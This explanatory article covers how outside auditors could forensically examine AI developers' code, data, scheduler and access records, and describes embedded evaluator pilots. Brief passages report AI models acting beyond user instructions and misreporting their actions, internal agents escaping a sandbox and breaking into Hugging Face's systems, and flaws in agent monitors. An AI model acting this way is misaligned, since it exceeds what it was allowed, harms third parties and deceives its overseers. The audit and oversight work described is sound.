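# Forensic examination of AI training and deployment records by outside technical auditors

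## What is a forensic examination of an AI developer's records?

A forensic examination of an AI developer's records is an inquiry into a specific allegation about how the developer trained, changed or used a model. Independent technical auditors from outside the company work on its premises with its code histories, data records, machine logs and similar material. They assume from the start that some of the records may be missing or false.

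People usually check a claim about an AI system by questioning the system and studying its answers. This may not work if an employee alleges that the company trained a model in secret, altered one without telling its users, or reserves one for a handful of people. Outsiders cannot query a model whose existence the company denies. But training a large model takes many machines, a lot of data and usually several people, and their work normally leaves records in the company's systems.

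### From pretraining to release

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. A training run is one continuous computation that sets or changes them. The first big run for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is pretraining. Engineers start with random weights and run a program that takes a stretch of text, computes the model's prediction for each next word or word-fragment, measures the error, and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this over trillions of fragments, on thousands of AI chips, for weeks or months.

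Pretraining produces many kinds of records. Engineers keep the training code in version control, software that records each change with its author and date. A data team collects and filters the text and notes where it came from. Someone submits the run to a job scheduler, which assigns computing jobs to machines and records who ran what, where and for how long. The training program periodically saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at that point, so that the run can resume after a hardware failure.

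A newly pretrained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant, so the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on example conversations or by rewarding answers that score highly. Fine-tuning starts from an existing checkpoint and produces a new one. It usually takes far less computing than the original run, which makes it easier to overlook. It leaves the same kinds of records, but fewer of them: perhaps a small change to the code, a dataset, a job, and a new checkpoint.

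Staff can use a trained model as soon as someone loads it onto a server. This internal use leaves a log of requests and a serving configuration, which records which checkpoint runs on which machines and who may access it. Some models are never released, which is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing. For example, OpenAI cancelled a planned release in September 2026 after tests showed that the model could act beyond a user's instructions and misreport what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

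To release a model, engineers route public traffic to a checkpoint, add filters, and write a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. They can change any of these later without retraining the model, and a well-kept configuration history records each change.

Across these stages an auditor has five types of record to work with:

- Code histories, from version control, which show what the training and serving programs did at a given date and who changed them.
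- Data records, which ideally give the data lineage: where training data came from, how staff changed it and which run used it.
- Job-scheduler records, which tie a computation to an account, a set of machines and a span of time.
- Configuration and system-prompt histories, which show what a deployed system consisted of on a given day.
- Access logs, which show which account read, copied or queried something, and when.

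An auditor also has to know whether the file on a disk is the file that a record refers to. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the whole string is different and begins 185f8db3. A checkpoint that fills a disk yields a string of the same length. If the training program logged a checkpoint's hash in April, an auditor can compute the hash of the file on disk in November and check whether it is still the April file. A match does not establish that the developer made the April entry honestly, or that the April run produced only one checkpoint.

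### An invented allegation

Suppose an employee of an AI developer claims that last spring a few executives had engineers fine-tune the company's flagship model on undisclosed data, then kept the resulting model for themselves. The company denies it.

That is really several claims, and some could be true while others are false:

- Someone ran a fine-tuning job last spring that started from a flagship checkpoint.
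- The job used data that appears in none of the datasets the company has declared.
- A new checkpoint came out of it, and may still exist.
- A few people used that checkpoint, and nobody else could.
- Executives ordered all this.

The records provide fairly direct evidence on the first four. The fifth is harder because a log links a job to an account, and an executive can tell someone in person to run a job without logging in.

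### How it differs from an evaluation or an assurance audit

In a model evaluation, the evaluator tests the model's behaviour by giving it tasks or hostile prompts and scoring the answers. How much the evaluator can do depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into types. With black-box access an outsider can only send inputs and study outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the model's internal activity and the ability to fine-tune it, and many levels of access fall between the two. Outside-the-box access provides information about development and deployment, such as source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. It lets an auditor examine methods, data and source code, which neither black-box nor white-box access permits, but on its own it does not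 let the auditor query the model.

A forensic examination depends almost entirely on outside-the-box access. An auditor with complete white-box access to the public flagship model still could not tell whether a second, fine-tuned copy sits on another disk. Casper and colleagues mention that Google, while lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated. Even if Google was right about performance, its argument does not apply to a dispute about what someone did in the past.

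The depth of access matters too. The same paper points out that a model card, a developer's short summary of its model, gives less information than the full documentation from training and testing. A forensic auditor probably has to go further still, to the raw logs behind the documentation, because an executive with something to hide would have kept it out of the summary.

An assurance audit is closer to a forensic examination. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance as evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective. It considers giving internal auditors access to logs, codebases and infrastructure, so they could draw on much of the same material as a forensic examiner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that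 outside auditors use non-public information, such as details of training processes and computing allocation, to verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards.

An assurance auditor, however, mostly begins with a statement by the company and looks for evidence that supports or contradicts it, usually presuming that the company kept its records in good faith. A forensic auditor begins with an accusation that the company disputes, and has to consider that someone may have edited the records to defeat the inquiry. Brundage and colleagues do allow for deception, but they say auditors could rule out deception that matters only at the highest of their four levels of assurance, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. One could see a forensic examination as a narrow piece of that top level, applying the same suspicion to one event instead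 of a whole company. The narrower scope ought to make it more practicable, though ruling out deception would still be difficult.

Current external assurance also largely leaves out risks from the internal use of frontier models before release, as Gomez and colleagues note. The executives' private model would fall into this gap.

### Four kinds of allegation

Allegations of this sort come in roughly four kinds, and each points to different records.

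| Allegation | What it amounts to | Records that bear on it most |
|---|---|---|
| An undeclared training run | The developer left a whole run off the list it gave to its board, a regulator or an auditor | Job-scheduler records; access logs for checkpoint storage; code histories |
| Undeclared data or objectives within a declared run | The run is on the list, but the description omits some of the data or some of what the run rewarded | Data records; code histories; the run's configuration |
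| A covert change to a deployed system | Users reach a different model or system prompt from the one the company described | Configuration and system-prompt histories; code histories |
| Private use of an unreleased model | A few people query a model that colleagues do not know about | Access logs; serving configurations; job-scheduler records |

The invented case combines an undeclared run with private use. It could also have been the second kind if the executives' helper had added the extra data to a fine-tuning job that was already listed. An auditor who searched only for unlisted jobs would then miss it.

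A real dispute of the second kind arose in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. An anonymous post, as translated in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, alleged that company leaders had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into post-training, the stage after pretraining. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and a model trained on those questions will get a score that overstates its ability. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, called the claim that Meta had trained on test sets "simply not true".

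A separate complaint was about which model had earned the scores. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had advertised a score of 1417 for its Maverick model on LM Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers; when critics objected, Meta replied that it had been experimenting. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that the company later admitted to using unreleased versions, fine-tuned for specific tasks, to raise its benchmark results. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, who then told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

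The later statements don't prove the original post. Al-Dahle denied training on test sets, and Meta and LeCun conceded choosing a different model for each test, which is consistent with his denial. The post alleges a suggestion by leaders, which staff may or may not have followed. Data records could largely settle whether Meta trained on test sets. An auditor would list the datasets used in each post-training run and search them for benchmark questions. To check the concession about different models, the auditor would compare the hash of the checkpoint behind each published score with the hash of the released one.

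The other dispute concerns a covert change to a deployed system. In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased (Roose, 2024). He had heard that Microsoft went ahead without approval from the two companies' joint deployment safety board. According to Microsoft, the companies set up the board's processes in 2021 to review frontier models before first release or further deployment.

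Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After publication, he said the company had found, "after more research", that Bing ran a small "flight", a limited live test, which mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though approval came later. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the same lapse in court in 2026 and added that the model itself had posed no huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems not to have told the company's own board of directors about it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a New Yorker profile in which an employee asks a director whether she knows about "the breach" in India, which Altman had left out of hours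 of briefings.

The initial denial may not have been a lie, because a spokesman for a very large company may not know which model answered a small share of search queries two years earlier. The natural place to check would be the serving configurations, but those would have been Microsoft's, so an auditor with access only to OpenAI's systems might have seen no more than the handover of a model. At least one piece of evidence was public, a complaint that Fortune (2023) found on Microsoft's support forum. It was dated 23 November 2022 and came from a user to whom the chatbot had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". The complaint is consistent with an early test in India, but it does not identify the model. The newspaper story exists in two versions, and the syndicated copy in the NZ Herald still has Shaw's denial without the reversal.

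### Why it is harder to show that nothing else happened

Both disputes progressed when someone showed that a specific event had happened. One good piece of evidence can be enough to show this. In the invented case, it might be a scheduler entry from last spring, together with a checkpoint whose hash matches the one the job logged.

The auditors would still need to interpret such a find. Safety researchers also fine-tune models to search for dormant harmful abilities, a technique that Casper and colleagues recommend to auditors. These researchers have good reason to restrict access to the resulting models, and their work could look much like the executives' secret project in the scheduler's records. The auditors would have to examine the data, the approvals and the later use of the checkpoint to tell the two apart.

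Showing that no secret run took place requires completeness, meaning that the records shown include everything that happened. The auditors need to know every place where a run could have happened, including machines the company rents. They need records without gaps from each place, and some reason to think that nobody has rewritten them. Hashes help little here because auditors can use them to check the files they have, but not to discover files the company withheld.

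A little probability makes the point more exact. Let *p* be the probability, before any search, that the secret run happened, and *d* the probability that the search would find it if it did. Assume that the auditors never mistake an innocent job for the secret one. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the run happened is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

In an illustrative case, *p* is 0.3. If the records are nearly complete and *d* is 0.8, an empty search lowers the probability to about 0.08. If the executives could easily have kept the job out of the records, so that *d* is 0.2, an empty search lowers it only to about 0.26. A report that a search found nothing therefore means little until the auditors can say how likely the search was to succeed.

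This is awkward for an honest company too, because no single document would clear it. The most helpful evidence is a total that does not depend on the list under suspicion. Auditors can compare the chip time available last spring with the time the declared jobs used. They can also ask a cloud provider directly what the company rented.

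## Who could carry it out, and what access have developers granted?

Comparing totals of chip time is work for an engineer, while questioning a cloud provider is closer to what an accountant does. An examination of the invented allegation would need both, and probably three other kinds of specialist:

- Training-infrastructure engineers have built or run the systems that train large models. They can look at a scheduler entry and judge whether the job was the right size for fine-tuning or was more likely a routine test. On their own they might take the entry at face value, because in their ordinary work nobody forges one.
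- Digital forensics examiners recover and authenticate computer evidence, often for courts. They can copy a disk without altering it and notice a timestamp that doesn't fit its neighbours. Most have probably never worked on a training cluster, and they could preserve a folder of checkpoints perfectly without seeing that the sequence has a gap.
- Forensic accountants trace money and look for transactions that someone left out of the books. They might find an invoice for rented chips that no declared project used, but they could not say what ran on the chips.
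- Security specialists understand accounts, permissions and login records. Much of their training concerns intruders, and an executive who logs in with a valid password does not look like one.
- Lawyers settle what the auditors may open, whom they may interview and how to protect the employee who complained. Without technical colleagues they would depend on interviews and on whatever documents the company chose to hand over.

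These specialists would have to work on the same evidence together. Suppose they find a scheduler entry for a job. The engineer thinks the job is about the right size. The forensics examiner checks whether anyone changed the entry later, and the security specialist works out who could use the account that submitted it. Then the lawyer arranges an interview with the account's owner. The accountant may have nothing to add unless the job ran on rented machines.

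Few organisations are likely to employ all of these people. Brundage and colleagues list AI evaluation groups, law firms, accounting firms, government bodies and penetration testers (who break into systems with the owner's permission) as possible providers. They propose that one lead auditor hire the others as subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole result. They also suggest that the lead auditor sign the findings, since research on financial audits found that requiring a signature improved results.

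### Independence in a small field

The engineers are probably the hardest to recruit. Few organisations train frontier models, so many of the people who know how to do it work, or recently worked, for a company that an auditor might have to examine. Many also own shares in such a company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that excluding all of these people could leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They also favour cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. If a long cooling-off period would rule out too many candidates, a recent employee could join as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task.

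This compromise suits a forensic examination fairly well. An engineer who left the company last year knows the quirks of its scheduler, but may be a friend of whoever ran the disputed job. The engineer could explain how the system normally behaves and let someone else judge particular entries.

Auditors' dependence on client fees is a separate problem. A common benchmark in other industries is that a client threatens an audit firm's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. A specialist firm might find it hard to stay below that because there are so few frontier developers. Making the fee independent of the result helps, but an auditor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and want tighter rules at the top two. At the third level, they specify that the money must come from someone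 other than the company under audit. The case for outside funding is at least as strong when a forensic examination concerns an accused company.

### Using AI to read the logs

A large developer's logs can be far too long for a small team to read. In the summer of 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated an incident at OpenAI. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the scale of the incident forced the two groups to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

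If the AI tool that reads the logs is unreliable, finding nothing is weaker evidence that there was no secret run. In the earlier example, *d*, the chance that a search would find the secret run, was 0.8. If 0.8 is only the probability that the logs contain a trace of the run, and the tool would flag such a trace half the time, then *d* falls to 0.4. An empty search then leaves the probability of the run at about 0.20 instead of 0.08. Auditors can estimate how often the tool works by adding made-up entries to a copy of the logs and counting how many it flags. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the made-up entries resemble the real one, which the auditors have not seen.

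Logs this sensitive may have to stay on the company's premises, where the most convenient strong model for auditors to use is the company's own. This creates a conflict of interest, because the company controls the model's version, system prompt and filters. Auditors would be relying on that model to investigate a claim that the company's leaders secretly made and kept another one. The company might also be able to read the auditors' queries and learn what they suspect. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop a company from observing or influencing an auditor's tests, and the same rule makes sense here.

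Auditors could run a model with downloadable weights on machines they control, even if it is less capable. Or they could use the company's model only to find leads. If it flags a harmless entry, the person who checks it loses an hour. But if it flags nothing, the auditors should give that result little weight, at least until an independent tool has searched the same logs.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

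How much a team can conclude also depends on what the company lets it see. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be about a company's safety and security practices. They also estimate costs, but call those figures very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | Duration and rough cost | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
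|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Queries to several versions of one system; a little non-public information about it | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems or training runs; any intentional concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Partial access to model internals; samples of training logs; compute allocation records; some training data; staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Undisclosed training runs; "shadow" systems; sophisticated fraud |
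| 3. High | Full access to all models; training data; detailed logs; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed runs, given adequate compute accounting | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident logs throughout the infrastructure; short-notice inspections; several independently chosen teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including relatively small hidden runs | Methods of deception that the designers of the checks did not know about |

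A level 2 auditor receives compute allocation records and samples of training logs but cannot find an undisclosed run, because the auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. If the executives' run is one of many thousands of jobs, a sample will probably miss it, and the allocation records may contain only what the company has declared.

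At level 3, the audit covers all of the company's activities, and auditors can use compute accounting, which compares available chip time with declared chip time. But the sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for this level rules out only undisclosed runs "exceeding the agreed threshold", and a fine-tuning job could easily be too small to reach it. Only their description of level 4 extends to relatively small hidden runs. When they wrote, they thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

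Auditors might be able to investigate the invented allegation sooner than that, because the employee has named a season, a starting model and a type of job. If the records are intact, a team with roughly the level 2 material and the right to choose which weeks of logs to open might well find the run. Clearing the company would require access closer to level 3 or 4.

If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as standards for financial auditors allow. This seems right for a forensic examination but needs some care. Refusing to show last spring's scheduler records is some evidence of a secret run, but a company might also refuse in order to hide an unannounced product. A neutral third party could examine the records and determine the reason.

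### The first assessments inside developers

Until 2026, most outside evaluators tested models remotely. That year a few began working inside developers' offices, with some access to internal systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the policy institute GovAI, call this an embedded assessment.

METR reportedly carried out the first exercise of this kind at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

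The second case, the investigation at OpenAI, is the closest of these cases to a forensic examination because it concerned a past event. OpenAI's internal models had escaped a sandbox (a closed test environment) and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research worked on site for six days to study what the agents had done. They could not query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

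Those limits would be more serious in the invented case. The investigators at OpenAI were asking how AI agents had behaved, and the company also had good reason to want the answer. But auditors who suspect that executives ordered a secret job need direct access to the infrastructure data.

### Pledges of "employee-like" access

Several chief executives promised outside evaluators more access in September. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, calling them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

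Evaluators responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), dated 18 September and signed by more than 100 people. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Kokotajlo, who had spoken publicly about the Bing tests in India. They ask for access equivalent to that of a developer's "highly privileged employees", private conversations with relevant staff, full editorial control, direct contact with the company's board, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. They would exclude evaluators who do other significant business with the developer. Some signatories run evaluation organisations, so they have a professional interest in the outcome, but most of these conditions would be familiar to a financial auditor.

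The letter also recommends AEF-1, a standard for evaluation contracts, and links to METR's May 2026 frontier risk report as an early example of its use. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

OpenAI soon published terms of its own. They set out four areas for assessors to test and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before the findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). At the end of the month, Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, welcomed the companies' commitments in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But it warned that the assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over decisions.

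Charnock and colleagues turn the general promise into seven questions: what evaluators may examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms govern the work, what they publish, and to whom they take serious concerns. They list options for each; visits, for example, could be at the developer's discretion, periodic, prompted by an event, or unannounced. They recommend continuous assessment, with a targeted investigation after a serious incident or material change, and detailed public reports at least quarterly. Evaluators would first take their findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, then take serious or unresolved ones to the board and, if other mechanisms fail, eventually to a government body.

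An employee's allegation could also reasonably prompt a targeted investigation. If the allegation concerns executives, the auditors should be able to go to the board first, rather than to a senior employee who reports to those executives.

"Employee-like" access is also a poor measure of what a forensic auditor needs. Charnock and colleagues define it by comparison with employees who do similar risk assessments, or with senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as their developers intend. If the executives in the invented case kept a private model, these employees could not see it either. The auditors would need access closer to a system administrator's, including storage and accounts that most staff never encounter.

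### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They differ a good deal:

- Apollo would place six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They would examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it.
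- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to six weeks on site from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, as well as selected alignment tests, many transcripts from past training and test runs, and OpenAI's written safety arguments.
- METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. It could sample checkpoints, recorded attempts and monitoring records from that run, and choose its own priorities within agreed limits. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, had only preliminary agreement.
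- Goodfire would use its own software to study models' internal activity during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and publish some findings along the way.

The details for METR and Goodfire come from OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz, a blogger also known as thezvi, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks the Goodfire arrangement looks much like contract work. Transluce, by contrast, takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace.

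These four pilots study how models behave and how well safeguards work. None investigates misconduct by a company's leaders, so good results from all four would provide almost no evidence about whether executives had a private model.

OpenAI's general list of the material it opened to assessors includes checkpoints, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff, depending on what each assessor needs. That covers part of what an auditor would want from code and data records. The list does not mention job-scheduler records or logs of who opened a stored checkpoint, which are the records most likely to reveal an unlisted run or a private model. The pilots resemble level 1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale in their length and narrowness, though Transluce's transcripts and safety documents are more typical of level 2.

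Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

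These rules are inconvenient for a study of model behaviour, but they would make a forensic examination nearly impossible in the hypothetical case, because the employee with the allegation could not approach the auditors without the company finding out. A forensic team would need a confidential channel for staff and the right to choose whom to interview.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has some merit, because casual remarks are often wrong and a forensic auditor should also want corroboration. But a forensic auditor could hardly rely on an accused company for that corroboration, so in practice it would have to establish what employees said independently.

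Transluce can send only people whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may request more access during the examination, and will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also raise a concern directly with the committee, which auditors would need to do if executives were under suspicion.

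Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and objected to an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Both statements appear in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports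 Meinke's complaint but not Chen's reply.

Nightingale sided with Apollo. In a memo that Faisal quotes, it wrote that the access on offer was less than OpenAI had announced in November and was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

The November announcement partly supports each side. For the first stage it promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", which is hard to reconcile with access to only one part of one model's training. But it promised only "relevant" training data, without saying who would decide what was relevant. Chen's phrase "initial access" may mean that OpenAI planned to widen access later and that Meinke was describing the full scope. The talks were still under way when Faisal's article appeared on 5 December, so the access could still change.

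A word like "relevant" in the access terms would cause more problems in a forensic examination, because the company would decide which records bear on an accusation against its own leaders. The terms would have to name the systems and the dates. In the invented case, they might cover every job scheduler the company used between March and June, including on rented machines, and every place where it stores checkpoints.

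### Trade secrets and editorial control

Developers have good reasons to restrict outsiders. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone working on site will see more sensitive information than a remote tester, sometimes by accident. A rival or hostile government that obtained a copy of the weights could use the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen. They add that privacy law limits access to some datasets, that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain material, and that an auditor who serves several developers might carry information from one to another.

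Most of these are reasons to control how auditors work, and need not reduce what they can examine. A company can vet auditors, supervise them, limit what they can take off-site and impose a cooling-off period before they work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work can be safer than remote access to the same systems, because the developer can add physical controls.

They also mention a less sympathetic worry, that evaluators will uncover improprieties and create legal or reputational trouble. A forensic examination is meant to find out whether there was an impropriety, so this worry can't justify withholding the records, though it is a good reason to be careful about publishing accusations the auditors haven't yet tested.

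Evaluators argue that they need editorial control because, if the company can edit the report, a reader cannot tell whether a favourable conclusion is what the evaluators found or what the company let them print. The AI Evaluator Forum letter therefore allows redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.

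OpenAI's agreements give Apollo and Transluce partial control over what they publish. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". That category is much broader than the letter allows and covers nearly everything a forensic auditor handles.

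The terms also bar Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, which would be a worse problem in the invented case. The restriction is understandable for a pilot, because a company may not want to reveal an unreleased product. But the executives' private model is internal-only by definition, so under the same rule auditors could find it, confirm every part of the allegation and be unable to tell the public. They could still inform the Safety and Security Committee, which receives Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

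A forensic contract could send the full evidence to a body that the accused executives do not control, and let the auditors publish their conclusion and a list of the records that the company refused to open. The company could redact technical details, such as how it trained the model, without hiding whether the training run took place.

OpenAI wants time to fix problems before publication, which is reasonable when an evaluator has found a security hole that attackers could use. With a secret run last spring, there is nothing comparable to fix. The company should still see a draft to correct factual errors, and Brundage and colleagues would have auditors record its objections where appropriate, so that readers can see how they were handled. Auditors would be wise to secure copies of the evidence before sending anyone the draft.

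### Legal requirements for outside evaluators

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, but some rules also call for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the AI Act, requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations. An Illinois law, SB 315, obliges large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, including its requirement to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Code's requirement concerns tests of models, so it would not by itself lead an auditor to examine the scheduler records. An Illinois auditor might come closer to doing so if the developer's framework made commitments about internal use that a private model would break.

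## What do code, configuration and system-prompt histories show?

The code history is probably the tidiest record that auditors will find at a developer. Engineers maintain it for their own work, whether or not anyone plans to inspect it. It is a poorer guide to what the developer ran, because each run also depends on settings, which are often stored elsewhere with a less complete history.

### How version control works

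Most software companies use Git, a free version-control program. A project's files and their history together form a repository. When an engineer finishes a change, they save it as a commit, which contains:

- a snapshot of every file in the project
- the hash of the previous commit
- the name of the person who wrote the change, and the date they wrote it
- the name of the person who put the commit into its present form, and the date they did so
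- a short message explaining the change.

Git hashes all of this together and uses the result as the commit's name. If *H* is the hash function, the name of the *n*th commit is

*h*ₙ = *H*(files, *h*ₙ₋₁, names, dates, message).

Each commit contains its parent's hash, so its own hash depends on every earlier commit. If someone alters a line in commit 40 of a 100-commit history, the hash of commit 40 changes. Commit 41 then has to contain a different parent hash, which changes its own hash, and so on up to commit 100. An auditor who has the old hash of commit 100 from a reliable place, such as a build log from April, can detect the change by comparing that one hash with the current one.

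The hash chain does not stop anyone from rewriting the history. Git has ordinary commands for this, and engineers routinely use them to tidy up unfinished work. Rewriting produces a new chain that is internally consistent, so an auditor can detect the change only by comparing the new chain with a hash or copy that survives from the old one.

Names and dates in Git commits are also weaker evidence than they look. Git takes the author's name from a settings file on the engineer's computer and the dates from that computer's clock, and the engineer can set all of them to anything. Some companies require engineers to sign commits with a cryptographic key, which helps as long as nobody shares or steals the key. A commit's author date and commit date can also differ for innocent reasons. If someone moves an old change onto newer code, Git keeps the author date and updates the commit date. If a change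 has an author date in March and a commit date in November, someone may have falsified the record, or a colleague may have returned to an old experiment.

A branch is a movable label that points to a commit. Engineers create one to try something out, then either merge the work into the main branch or abandon it. Deleting a branch removes only the label. By default, Git keeps commits that no label leads to for some weeks before deleting them. Hosting services may keep them longer, and any colleague who downloaded the branch may still have a copy.

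Engineers work on their own copies and upload their commits to a shared server. The server records which logged-in account uploaded which commits, and when, using its own clock. It usually also records who reviewed and approved each change. An upload often triggers an automated build, in which another machine assembles the program, tests it and logs the commit's hash. An engineer cannot backdate any of these records by changing the clock on a laptop. A server administrator might be able to backdate them, so auditors should look for the same event in the logs of several systems with different administrators.

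### What an auditor compares

A training run normally starts from a configuration file, which lists settings such as the starting checkpoint, the datasets, the number of steps and where to save the results. A well-designed training program also logs the hash of the commit it ran. The auditor can fetch that commit and check whether the configuration is compatible with it. If a configuration dated 10 April switches on an option that an engineer added to the code on 2 May, either the run used different code or someone wrote the configuration after that date.

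Even this has a common innocent explanation. Researchers often launch experiments before committing their latest edits, and the log then records the last commit before those edits. Some tools save the uncommitted edits alongside the commit hash. Without those edits, an auditor knows only roughly which code ran.

Other comparisons work in a similar way, and nearly all of them can mislead.

| Comparison | What would look odd | How it could be innocent |
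|---|---|---|
| A change and its review | Nobody approved it, or a reviewer approved 2,000 lines within a minute | It was an emergency fix, or the reviewer trusted the author |
| A commit's date and its upload time | A commit dated March first reached the server in November | Someone uploaded old work from a laptop |
| Old build logs and the current history | A log names a commit that the repository no longer contains | An engineer tidied up an unfinished branch |
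| Lists of branches before and after the allegation | A branch disappeared a week after the employee complained | The server deletes branches automatically once they are merged |
| Activity from week to week | A busy project has no commits for nine days | There was a holiday, or the team moved to another repository |

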